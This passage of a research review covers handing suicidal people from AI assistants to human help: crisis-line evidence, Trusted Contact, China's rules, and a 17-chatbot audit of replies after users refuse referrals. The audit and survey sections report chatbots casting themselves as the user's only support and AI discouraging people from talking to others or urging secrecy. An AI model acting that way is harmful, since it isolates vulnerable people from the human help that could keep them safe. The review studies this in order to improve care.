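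We shouldn't take the 79.6% literally. Most people who call a crisis line while suicidal would survive the next few weeks without a follow-up call, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. The answers are better evidence that people valued the calls. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports an even higher figure, which needs the same caution: 88.1% of 437 suicidal callers said the original call had stopped them from killing themselves. That study also excluded anyone who had needed emergency services, and these were the people most likely to be angry about them.

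Follow-up calls can also be unwelcome. In *Patient perspectives on an intervention after suicide attempt*, many patients liked being able to talk without having to travel, and one felt as if a friend was checking in. But some found the calls intrusive when they were too frequent, and some disliked not knowing when the phone would ring. Agreeing on times in advance would solve at least the problem of unexpected calls.

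The evidence on warm handoffs in clinics is mixed. *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (2018) looked back at patients referred to behavioural health clinicians in a hospital serving many low-income people. Patients who got a warm handoff were no more likely to attend their first appointment than other referred patients (odds ratio 0.96, where 1 means no difference). The doctors may have used warm handoffs for the patients they most expected to miss the appointment, which could hide a benefit. The introduction may also have helped, but not with the obstacles that kept people away, such as cost or work.

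A more recent study, *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care* (2025), tested a less intensive version, in which a member of the psychology team met the patient briefly and booked a later appointment. The study covered 171 referred patients, and according to a conference abstract about it, such an introduction can improve engagement. However, whether a patient got one depended partly on staff remembering to notify the team, so patients who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

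The evidence is better for having the first service make the contact, at least outside mental health. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, a systematic review, covers help with needs such as childcare and housing. In one study, 41% of children connected with an education service after a direct referral, compared with 18% after an indirect one. In another, connections rose from 5% to 75% when the programme switched to direct referrals. But in a third, adding on-site help to an indirect referral made no clear difference to use of the service (21.4% versus 17.4%).

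All of this research measures whether people turn up at a clinic days or weeks later. A handoff to a crisis counsellor takes minutes, and the main danger is that the person drops out while waiting. A warm handoff might therefore be worth doing in a crisis even if it doesn't raise clinic attendance, but the clinic studies don't test this.

### How handoffs fail

The next helper may not answer, or may be outside the caller's area. When a 988 centre can't take a call from its own state, the system passes it to a national backup centre, where counsellors may know less about local services. In May 2026, the share of calls answered in-state ranged from 62% in the District of Columbia to 99% in Mississippi and Rhode Island, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). About three in four centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey.

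GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reports that as of March 2026 the 988 network routed calls by approximate location, but texts and chats by area code or zip code. Someone who had moved from Ohio to Oregon and kept their phone number could text 988 and reach a counsellor in Ohio. The government plans to start routing texts by location by April 2027. It also set a goal for local centres to answer more than 90% of texts and chats by September 2026. A centre that just met this goal would still leave almost one in ten to be answered elsewhere or not at all.

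Emergency crews couldn't find the person on about 5,600 of the 38,759 dispatches in Drapeau's data, or one in seven. Dispatch rates have also varied widely between centres, from 0.5% to 8.5% of calls in a 2007 sample of four. Some centres may have had more callers in acute danger, but that seems unlikely to explain a seventeenfold difference. Drapeau acknowledges that two counsellors may assess the same situation differently, and that the definition of imminent risk needs to be clearer about how soon "imminent" is.

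A dispatch can also do harm when it works as planned, because the people who arrive may be police officers. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), an advocacy report based mainly on the experiences of people who sought help, calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, an outlet critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the policy 988 adopted in 2022 was functionally not that different from the old one. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* reports that staff at helplines for young people were also apprehensive about calling the police.

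Fear of such visits is easier to measure than the harm they do. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they could end up in jail. Some of these people may never call, and call records won't show how that harms them.

Supporters of keeping involuntary dispatch argue that some callers would die without it. In Mishara's 33 calls, eight people changed their minds about the attempt, but for 19 the researchers observed neither a change of mind nor a dispatch. Once someone has taken an overdose and stopped answering, nothing less invasive is left to try. The case is much weaker for someone who is still talking, and the main dispute is over how long a counsellor should keep trying before sending help without consent. Nobody has measured how many deaths involuntary dispatches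 prevent or how many people they deter, so the evidence can't settle the dispute.

### What software could do, and where it needs people

An assistant could do much of the sender's work in a handoff. It could ask for the user's consent to contact a particular person at a particular time, as the clinic scripts do. It could draft the briefing in seconds and let the user correct it before sending, which would be better than a referral with no reason entered. The extra 10 to 15 minutes that discourage a busy clinician wouldn't be an obstacle for an assistant, so it could keep talking with the user while they wait for a crisis counsellor and ask the next day whether they got through.

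A handoff needs someone on the receiving side who has agreed to take over. 988 centres must set up formal relationships with their local 911 centre and any mobile crisis team, or document that they tried, so that both sides know in advance what to do in a crisis. An AI company would need similar arrangements with crisis lines. Without them, a counsellor may have no way to receive even an excellent briefing. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact avoids part of this problem by having the user name someone in advance.

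Some parts of a handoff also need a human on the sending side. A doctor who introduces a counsellor can honestly say "I've worked with her for years", which may be part of why the patient trusts the counsellor. Emergency services sometimes refuse to confirm that they reached someone even when a 988 centre asks, and they would probably be more reluctant to tell a chatbot. When they refuse, someone has to keep ringing around until they know the person is safe. If a company sends police to someone who has said no, a human should make that decision and have to justify it at a later review. Counsellors who talk to people in crisis every week still disagree about when sending police is right.

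Even without an arrangement with a crisis line, the assistant could offer to help Case B write a first text to 988, including the parts that are hardest to say, and keep the chat open until a counsellor replies.

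## How an AI assistant can bring in a human

Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to human support as of February 2026, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), their primer for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians. The companies relied on methods that create less human contact. The simplest is a hotline number in the assistant's reply. A banner with a button for calling or texting takes less effort from the user, and a message to someone they chose in advance takes none at the time. A company can also have a human reviewer read the conversation. A live counsellor who joined the chat would create the most contact.

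### Hotline numbers and banners

Most large assistants give out a crisis line, but the rest of the reply varies a lot. Saltz and Leibowicz collected several assistants' replies to questions about ways to die. One reply expressed sympathy, listed several lines and suggested turning to a friend, a doctor or a spiritual leader. Another was a one-sentence refusal followed by a web address. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off the conversation and showing a number isn't necessarily adequate support by clinical standards, even if it technically provides resources.

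Anthropic says Claude.ai uses a small separate model, called a classifier, to scan conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction. When the classifier finds them, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a phone call, or resources for the user's country. The user gets this offer even if Claude misreads the message or replies poorly, as long as the classifier detects the signs.

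ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the listings. It also supplies them for ChatGPT, where users can reach local lines through one-click messages, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. This should prevent an assistant from giving 988, the US crisis line, to someone in Manchester, England, provided the software has their correct location.

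Google announced a redesign of Gemini's version of this feature in April 2026. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that once the feature appears, the option to contact professional help stays available for the rest of the conversation. This is useful for people who ignore the first offer and later change their mind. It also looks like a change of approach, because two months earlier Saltz and Leibowicz had summarised Google's policy as redirecting the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

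Repeating the offer of human help doesn't guarantee that it works. The family of a 36-year-old man who died in Florida is suing Google, claiming that Gemini coached his suicide. Google responded that the chatbot had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, but if that is true, the referrals didn't prevent his death.

Mental health apps mostly use the same methods. Wysa, a wellbeing chatbot, has an SOS button that leads to helplines and a safety plan. It has also sold sessions with human coaches, but a coach who works by appointment isn't a crisis service.

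### Trusted Contact and parental alerts

A user can ignore a banner, but a friend who knows that something is wrong can ring them. ChatGPT first used this idea for teenagers, by alerting parents with a linked account when the teenager showed signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for adults, which started to roll out in May 2026 and works as follows:

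1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can name someone else.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern.
3. When it detects some, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation.
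4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app notification. It mentions only that the user has talked about self-harm in a worrying way, and suggests getting in touch with them. It links to advice on sensitive conversations but includes no details from the chat.

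In a crisis line's terms, such an alert falls somewhere between voluntary and involuntary. The user agreed to the arrangement, presumably at a calmer time, but not to this particular message. They can remove the contact in the settings at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if they remove it while a reviewer is still deciding whether to send an alert.

The warning in step 3 could make people hold back. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem in studies that survey suicidal volunteers several times a day. Volunteers may under-report their thoughts if they know that a "high-risk" answer will bring a phone call, although a study that tested this found mixed support. Warning the user still seems better, because someone who discovered a secret alert would have good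 reason never to confide in the assistant again.

An hour is a long time for someone who intends to die tonight, even if it is quick for a company with over a billion users. The reviewers assess the case but don't talk to the user, though they can sometimes involve other people. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that acute distress can lead to alerts to parents with linked accounts and, in rare cases, to law enforcement.

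Leaving out the chat details probably makes people more willing to enrol, but it also means the contact can't tell a passing remark from a plan for that night. The contact may also be asleep, and OpenAI doesn't describe a second contact or any check that the first one has read the message.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that the feature was hard to find. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. That may be because she seems to have been using voice mode, where the feature doesn't work yet. We can't tell from a handful of users how many people have missed the feature, and OpenAI told NPR only that adoption was "good".

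OpenAI also told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user writes about suicidal thoughts. The feature may not help that night, because it doesn't work until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thinks it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

Ursula Whiteside found Trusted Contact simple to set up, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups she ran with colleagues, people with experience of suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts will respond to a chatbot's nudge, because suicidal people often believe they are a burden. She also thinks a trained professional is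 better at helping someone choose a contact, but she still sees the feature as another opportunity for connection. Trusted Contact may therefore work best for people who already have someone they can tell.

### Helping people past their objections

Some crisis training for the general public teaches a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer). AI assistants already refer people to help, and researchers have tested whether software can also persuade them to accept it.

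In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied Koko, an app where users post about stressful situations and other users reply. The app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups. Software then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling the uncertain cases.

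All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services. The 805 in the control group then carried on using the app. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest got a menu of common objections, and tapping one showed a short reply that acknowledged the concern and corrected any misconception behind it. The most common objections were "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%).

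Hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treated group said they had, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is a relative increase of 23%, or one more person trying a service for every 11 treated. But almost 59% of participants never answered. If we assume none of them tried a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person for every 23 treated.

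The main weakness is that the study relies on people's own reports. People who have just read reasons to contact a helpline may be more inclined to say they did, and "tried" could mean opening a web page. Among people who had told the app they weren't in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some had denied a real crisis, but the figure could also be that high because people counted minor actions as using a service. Morris, who co-wrote the study, also co-founded Koko.

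The reply about the police gave the rate of such rescues as less than 1% of cases. This figure is about right for callers overall but far too low for callers at imminent risk, so an assistant shouldn't use it to reassure someone who has a plan.

A Dutch team tried the idea on the website of the national suicide prevention helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023) gives the reason: about 70% of people who took the site's self-test had severe suicidal thoughts, but only around one in ten test-takers went on to the page about contacting the helpline. The trial, reported in a second paper with the same title, randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts to general advice or to a text that addressed their particular objection to contacting the helpline, and 772 completed the trial.

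This time the researchers measured clicks on the helpline link. Of the people who got the tailored text, 33.1% clicked, compared with 35.7% of those who got general advice, a difference well within chance. The tailored text did raise people's stated likelihood of making contact. Both groups started at about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and afterwards the tailored-text group averaged 2.78 and the control group 2.55. Some people may have called later. The Dutch control group also had to name an objection, so if being asked for one is what helps, both groups benefited.

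Coppersmith and colleagues adapted the Koko method for 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts. Over two weeks, their tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded to it 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. The study had no control group, and the tool appeared even when intent was low, so many of these occasions may not have required a crisis line. They also cite a similar trial that found an increase in crisis service use, which was also reported use.

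The evidence that persuasion leads to more calls is therefore weak. The users' objections may be more useful to designers. Over half of the reluctant Koko users just wanted to chat, and 18.5% of the treated group reported using a crisis text line, compared with 5.2% who reported using a suicide hotline. People are probably more likely to use a button that opens a text conversation than one that dials a number.

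### China's rules

China came close to requiring a human to take over an AI conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. Its internet regulator included this requirement in draft rules for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’* summarised the draft as triggering human intervention in cases of distress.

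The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must respond to extreme emotions with calming content and encouragement to seek help. If it detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Just Security describes the same duty. Neither account mentions a human takeover, so the final version appears to have dropped that provision, though "intervene" could include one.

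The Measures go further than Trusted Contact by requiring providers' service agreements to make users supply necessary information, including a guardian or emergency contact, so the system doesn't depend on people finding a setting. But people who are required to name a contact may choose poorly, and for some users a relative is part of the danger.

The duty also depends on the type of product. The Measures cover services that imitate a personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction, but exclude work assistants and question-answering tools. Just Security reports that the largest platforms removed custom personas in response but kept their general assistants. The rule might therefore not cover someone who confides in a general assistant, as Sophie Rottenberg did.

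### What is missing from a warm handoff

The table sets the two main existing mechanisms, and a live counsellor in the chat, against the steps of a warm handoff.

| Step | Number or banner | Trusted Contact | Live counsellor in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | User decides whether to call | User agrees in advance | Assistant could ask at the time |
| Briefing | None | General reason only | User could approve a summary |
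| Three-way conversation | None | None | Possible |
| Confirmation of takeover | None | None described | Visible to everyone in the chat |

Trusted Contact could come closer with small changes. The notification could include an "I've reached them" button, and a second contact could get the message if the first contact didn't press it. Users could also choose, when they enrol or when the warning appears, to share more than the general reason with the contact.

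A live counsellor would suit the many people who just want to chat, and they wouldn't have to dial or start their story again. Crisis Text Line already answers people over WhatsApp, so staffing is a bigger obstacle than technology. If 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent and one in ten accepted a half-hour conversation, those conversations would take 90,000 hours a week. That would require 3,000 counsellors, each talking to users for 30 hours a week. The counsellors would also need to cover many languages and know the local services.

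Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists effective handoffs among the field's open challenges, especially for users who prefer talking to AI. Someone who chose the assistant because it isn't a person could leave if a counsellor joined without warning, so the assistant would have to ask before bringing one in.

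## What to do when the person refuses to be handed over

The person in Case B has told an assistant that they intend to die, has turned down the crisis line and wants to keep talking. Almost every kind of handoff at this point requires their agreement. Research on referrals suggests that refusal is closer to the normal outcome than the exception, though a developer might treat it as the exception.

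### Why refusal is the expected case

Even people who seek out a crisis service often don't take the next step that a counsellor suggests. *Digital crisis counseling during wartime* covers a chat service with German and Ukrainian users. When counsellors referred users elsewhere, 46.6% of the German users and 34.9% of the Ukrainian users reported following the referral. Many of the others had reasons that a phone number doesn't address. Of the 268 German users who hadn't followed the referral, 43.7% were scared that their parents would find out, 28.7% didn't feel confident enough to open up to a stranger, 22.8% feared ending up in a psychiatric unit, and 22.4% thought the situation was their own fault and that they didn't deserve help.

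Many others don't think they need help. Bruffaerts, Demyttenaere and Hwang (2011) report that among suicidal people around the world who hadn't sought treatment, 58% saw little need for it and 40% wanted to handle the problem alone. Only 15% mentioned practical barriers such as cost, and 7% mentioned stigma.

People may also become more likely to refuse as their state gets worse. Psychologists use the term *help negation* for the tendency of people with more severe suicidal thoughts or distress to want less help. In *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation* (2010), Wilson and Deane surveyed 302 Australian university students. Those with stronger suicidal thoughts were less inclined to seek help from friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to seek it from no one. When students also had more depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts were more strongly linked to avoiding help from friends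 and family and to seeking help from no one.

These studies mostly measure whether people intend to seek help, which can differ from whether they do. Bruffaerts and colleagues found that people who had attempted suicide were more likely to receive care than those who had only thought about it. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, a systematic review, also lists suicidal thoughts and attempts among the factors associated with more help-seeking. This may be partly because an attempt brings people into hospital whether or not they want help. The direction of cause is also unclear, because never asking for help may itself make people worse. Help negation is still a good reason not to treat a refusal as a sign that the person is fine.

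Researchers don't agree on what causes this refusal. According to *Cognitive, affective and social processes involved in help-negation after critical suicidal thoughts*, more than 20 studies have ruled out possible explanations. In *Can Hopelessness and Adolescents’ Beliefs and Attitudes About Seeking Help*, Wilson, Deane and Ciarrochi found that hopelessness couldn't explain the pattern among 269 high school students, but that beliefs and attitudes about professional help could explain it when the help was professional. If beliefs such as "they'll lock me up" drive the refusal, an assistant could help by talking about them with the person, but if the suicidal state itself makes people withdraw, talking may not help much until that state passes.

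### What 17 chatbots did after a refusal

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond to someone like Case B. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation had up to three phases:

1. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts in one of 15 ways that clinicians had adapted from the Columbia scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act.
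2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, beginning with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. Later refusals included the statements that talking to someone else wouldn't fix anything and that nobody would ever understand.
3. The user asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

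The main measure was *persistence*, the number of refusals in a row that a chatbot answered with another referral. Nepal and colleagues counted any suggestion to contact or be near another person as a referral, even a passing mention that 988 is always available.

Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they persisted once the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted longest, through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged only 0.01. In at least half of their conversations, eight of the chatbots dropped the referral as soon as the user first declined. Across all chatbots, 27.4% of conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

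The table gives results for seven of the chatbots. The safety and obstacle columns show shares of replies after a refusal, and the other two show shares of conversations.

| Chatbot | Still referring after 10 refusals | Asked about safety | Asked about obstacles to getting help | Referred again after the topic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
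| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

How long a chatbot keeps recommending help is, on its own, a poor guide to how well it handled the refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help, but it almost never asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped, but it asked about safety in every reply to a refusal and brought up outside help again in three quarters of its conversations once the subject had changed. The persistence measure ends at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that returns to the subject later gets the same score as one that gives up for good, which DeepSeek V4 Pro seems much closer to doing.

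None of the chatbots did much to find out why the user was refusing. They urged outside help in 8,818 replies but asked what was stopping the user from getting it in only 173 of them (2.0%). When a user says that nobody will ever understand, for example, an obvious follow-up is whether they have tried to tell someone and what happened.

The severity of the disclosure affected chatbots' persistence less than one might hope. They kept up the referral through an average of 3.01 refusals after a user expressed a passive wish to be dead, and 4.27 after a stated intention to act. Severity mattered more once the user had changed the subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 40.0% of conversations involving a passive wish and 68.4% of those involving intent.

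Nepal and colleagues compared consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five. The drop was large only for the two OpenAI lines, where mean persistence fell by about half. Both Claude lines were already close to zero, and Gemini Flash fell only slightly, from near the maximum. The data can't show why persistence fell. Developers may have decided that repeating a hotline number annoys people without helping them, or the change may be a side effect of training models to do what users ask.

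### Dropping the referral and becoming the support

Chatbots that stopped referring users sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Across the 17 chatbots, the rank correlation between persistence in referring and this framing was −0.80, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. A reply counted only if it positioned the chatbot as the support the user had, not if it merely offered to keep talking. The least persistent chatbots sent few replies in the refusal phase, which could have distorted the comparison, but the correlation was still −0.74 when Nepal and colleagues compared only replies to the first refusal.

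In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned outside help. Many people would find that reply comforting, and it is arguably kinder than giving another phone number. But it could confirm the user's belief that the chatbot is the only one they can talk to, and Claude couldn't keep that promise if the user hit a message cap an hour later.

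The correlation doesn't show that dropping a referral causes a chatbot to take on this role. Both could come from training a model to be warm and go along with the user's wishes. Support framing is also hard to code. A human coder agreed with the coding model on 84% of replies, the lowest agreement of the ten features analysed. On a sample of 200 replies, the coding model found support framing in 35.0%, while three other models found it in 14.5% to 28.0%. The 17 chatbots also amount to fewer than 17 independent cases, since four Claude models are among the least persistent.

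The audit is also limited because its scripted user had no history and gave the same answers every time, whereas real people explain their refusals, soften them and change their minds. The conversations went through the developers' programming interfaces, so they left out any safety features the consumer apps add, such as the crisis banner in Claude.ai. Most importantly, no real person took part, so the audit can't show whether the ninth referral helps someone or drives them away. Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be.

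### What people with suicidal thoughts report

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had used AI for emotional support and had experienced mental health problems in the past year. About half (51.5%) reported suicidal thoughts in that time, and most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

The most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person, which 62.4% selected. Worry about judgment or misunderstanding came next, at 53.0%. Only 30.7% said professional support was unaffordable, and 29.2% that it wasn't available soon enough. The list offered more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, and only 17.8% named burden as their most important reason, though no other reason was named more often. Since 62.4% worried about being a burden and only 40.1% had nobody they trusted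 to talk to, some of those who worried must have had someone, and suggesting that they call a friend would tell them nothing new.

One in five (21.3%) had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's and said nobody would be there to watch him if the hospital admitted them. An assistant that heard this could help look for someone to sit with him.

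People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more negative effects. The largest difference, 0.57 standard deviations, was in exposure to "harm-facilitating behaviour", in which an AI encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. People with suicidal thoughts also scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on reliance on AI and 0.42 higher on harmful or destabilising experiences.

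Overall, 54.0% had encountered at least one of the three behaviours. The most common was reinforcing an unfounded belief, at 46.0%, while 14.4% had used an AI that discouraged them from talking to others or suggested keeping secrets. At least one of the behaviours had been encountered by 44.1% of people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of people with such thoughts, and 90.5% of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

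More frequent use wasn't associated with more harmful replies (the correlation for emotional use was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero), so the pattern doesn't seem to come from people in worse states chatting more. They may bring up subjects on which chatbots respond badly, or interpret and remember replies differently, or the replies may have made them worse. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

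Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible AI responses to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and part of them wants to do it. In three of them, the AI gives resources or hands the person over:

- show standard crisis resources immediately
- acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources
- connect the person to a human immediately.

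In the other three, the AI stays more engaged:

- ask a few questions about safety and context, then tailor the resources or next steps
- ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay present while offering options
- continue the conversation, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear.

Acknowledging the person and then showing resources ranked highest. People disagreed about immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

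The researchers scored each group by subtracting the average rank it gave the three handoff responses from the average rank it gave the three engaged ones. A positive score means the group preferred handing off, and the highest possible score is 3. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year scored 1.30, those with such thoughts 0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk 0.07. This pattern fits help negation, but 0.07 is close to no preference, so the people at highest risk weren't against handoffs as a group. They were ranking first replies to a hypothetical person, and may want something different for themselves after refusing a handoff.

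### Suggesting a friend instead of a professional

The survey also found that people whose AI had more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 0.91) or a professional (1.09).

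The doubled odds of calling a friend after the assistant suggests one may not be caused by the suggestion. Someone who mentions a supportive sister gives the assistant a person to suggest, and is also more likely to call her anyway. The lack of a link for professional referrals is hard to interpret too, because 89.1% of participants had received them and most were already in care. Still, suggesting a friend when someone has refused a hotline takes little effort, and many of the objections to a hotline don't apply to a friend. The assistant should first ask whether there is someone the person feels safe with, because those close to them may not be supportive. *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people* quotes one participant who described being in a heap on the ground while their siblings looked on and laughed.

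### Respecting the refusal, repeating the referral, or asking why

The assistant could **respect the refusal**. Adults can normally turn down medical help, and they may know things the assistant doesn't, such as how their last hospital stay went. A person who feels listened to is also more likely to keep talking. The strongest objection is that the refusal may be part of the crisis. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, told the psychiatrist Allen Frances that people with overwhelming suicidal urges are in an altered state. Their attention narrows to thoughts of escape, and they don't realise that they probably won't feel this strongly in a few days or even hours.

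The objection to accepting a refusal is much stronger for some people than for others. *An exploration of suicidal ideation and attempts, and care use* points out that some people with passive suicidal thoughts cope well on their own. An assistant that overrode their judgment would be treating a long-standing condition as an emergency. The objection applies almost in full to Case B, who intends to die and couldn't reverse a wrong decision later.

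Another answer is to **repeat the referral**. Whiteside argues that chatbots should direct people towards human connection more firmly as distress rises, and should repeat every time that they are machines and that real human connection matters. Suicidal people are often ambivalent, so someone who refuses help may accept it half an hour later. The strongest objection is that repetition may make the person feel that nobody is listening, and then they leave. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, generic or repetitive responses were associated with worse outcomes (a correlation of 0.37), though people who felt worse may also have judged the replies more harshly. New wording wouldn't necessarily solve this. Gemini 3.7 Flash worded each reply to a refusal differently but kept making the same recommendation.

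How the person takes a referral also depends on what came before it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), based on a survey of 53 people and interviews with 16, studied chatbots that refuse to engage with sensitive subjects. Users and mental health professionals said the experience of a refusal begins with the user's expectations and continues after the referral. Someone who has talked to a warm assistant for weeks may take a sudden list of hotlines as rejection, even if the same list would have been fine in a first chat.

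The last option is to **stay and ask what is keeping the person from getting help**. Gatekeeper training teaches this to teachers, coaches and other laypeople who may be the first to notice that someone is suicidal. In QPR (question, persuade, refer), persuading includes listening to the person's reasons for not getting help and working through them together. The gatekeeper stays to get the person to other help, not just to keep them company.

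The strongest objection to asking is that it may keep Case B talking when they need someone in the room. A human gatekeeper can take the person to a clinic or sit with them until help comes, and a chatbot can do neither. There is also little evidence that the method works in chat. One trial that answered people's objections to crisis services increased reported contact with those services, but another did not increase clicks on a helpline link. If Whiteside is right about the altered state, someone in it may also be unable to reason about obstacles.

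For Case B, asking still looks like the best of the three options, mainly because it gives the assistant something new to offer. The assistant could start with "What would be the worst part of calling them?" If the person hates talking on the phone, the assistant can suggest a text line. If they don't want to burden their sister, it can help them write a short message asking her for one thing, such as staying on the phone for twenty minutes. If they fear the police, it should say that crisis lines sometimes send help without the caller's consent, and more often when the caller has a plan.

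The assistant needs to ask about danger as well as obstacles. It also needs to find out whether Case B has the means at hand and encourage them to put the means out of reach. Case B could agree to this while still refusing to call anyone. GPT-5.6 Luna gave such advice in 97.3% of its replies after a refusal and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 3.8%, so current models can do this, but many don't.

Asking doesn't rule out a later referral. The assistant could avoid mentioning the crisis line for a few messages, then bring it up again when something changes, such as when the person in Case B mentions being tired of fighting this alone. It should do so sooner, and more firmly, if the person moves closer to acting.

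### When to act without consent

Crisis lines send emergency services to some callers who haven't agreed, as a last resort. The argument for letting an AI company do something similar extends the objection to respecting refusals. If the person is in a brief state that they would later be glad to have survived, an alert may serve their own wishes better than respecting their refusal would. The argument also assumes that the alert will bring someone who can help, and that fear of such alerts won't do more harm, by keeping other people silent, than the alerts prevent.

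Speaking of Suicide disputes the last premise, predicting that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it started notifying the police, hotline staff or others. Nobody has measured this for chatbots, but the carer in the survey shows that the fear is real. Data from another field are consistent with the prediction. *Understanding the Profile and Needs of Abused Men* reports that 65.1% of callers to a UK domestic violence helpline said they wouldn't have called if it hadn't been confidential. People's guesses about what they would have done aren't very reliable, and callers about domestic abuse may differ from suicidal people, but the true figure would have to be far lower before a service could ignore it.

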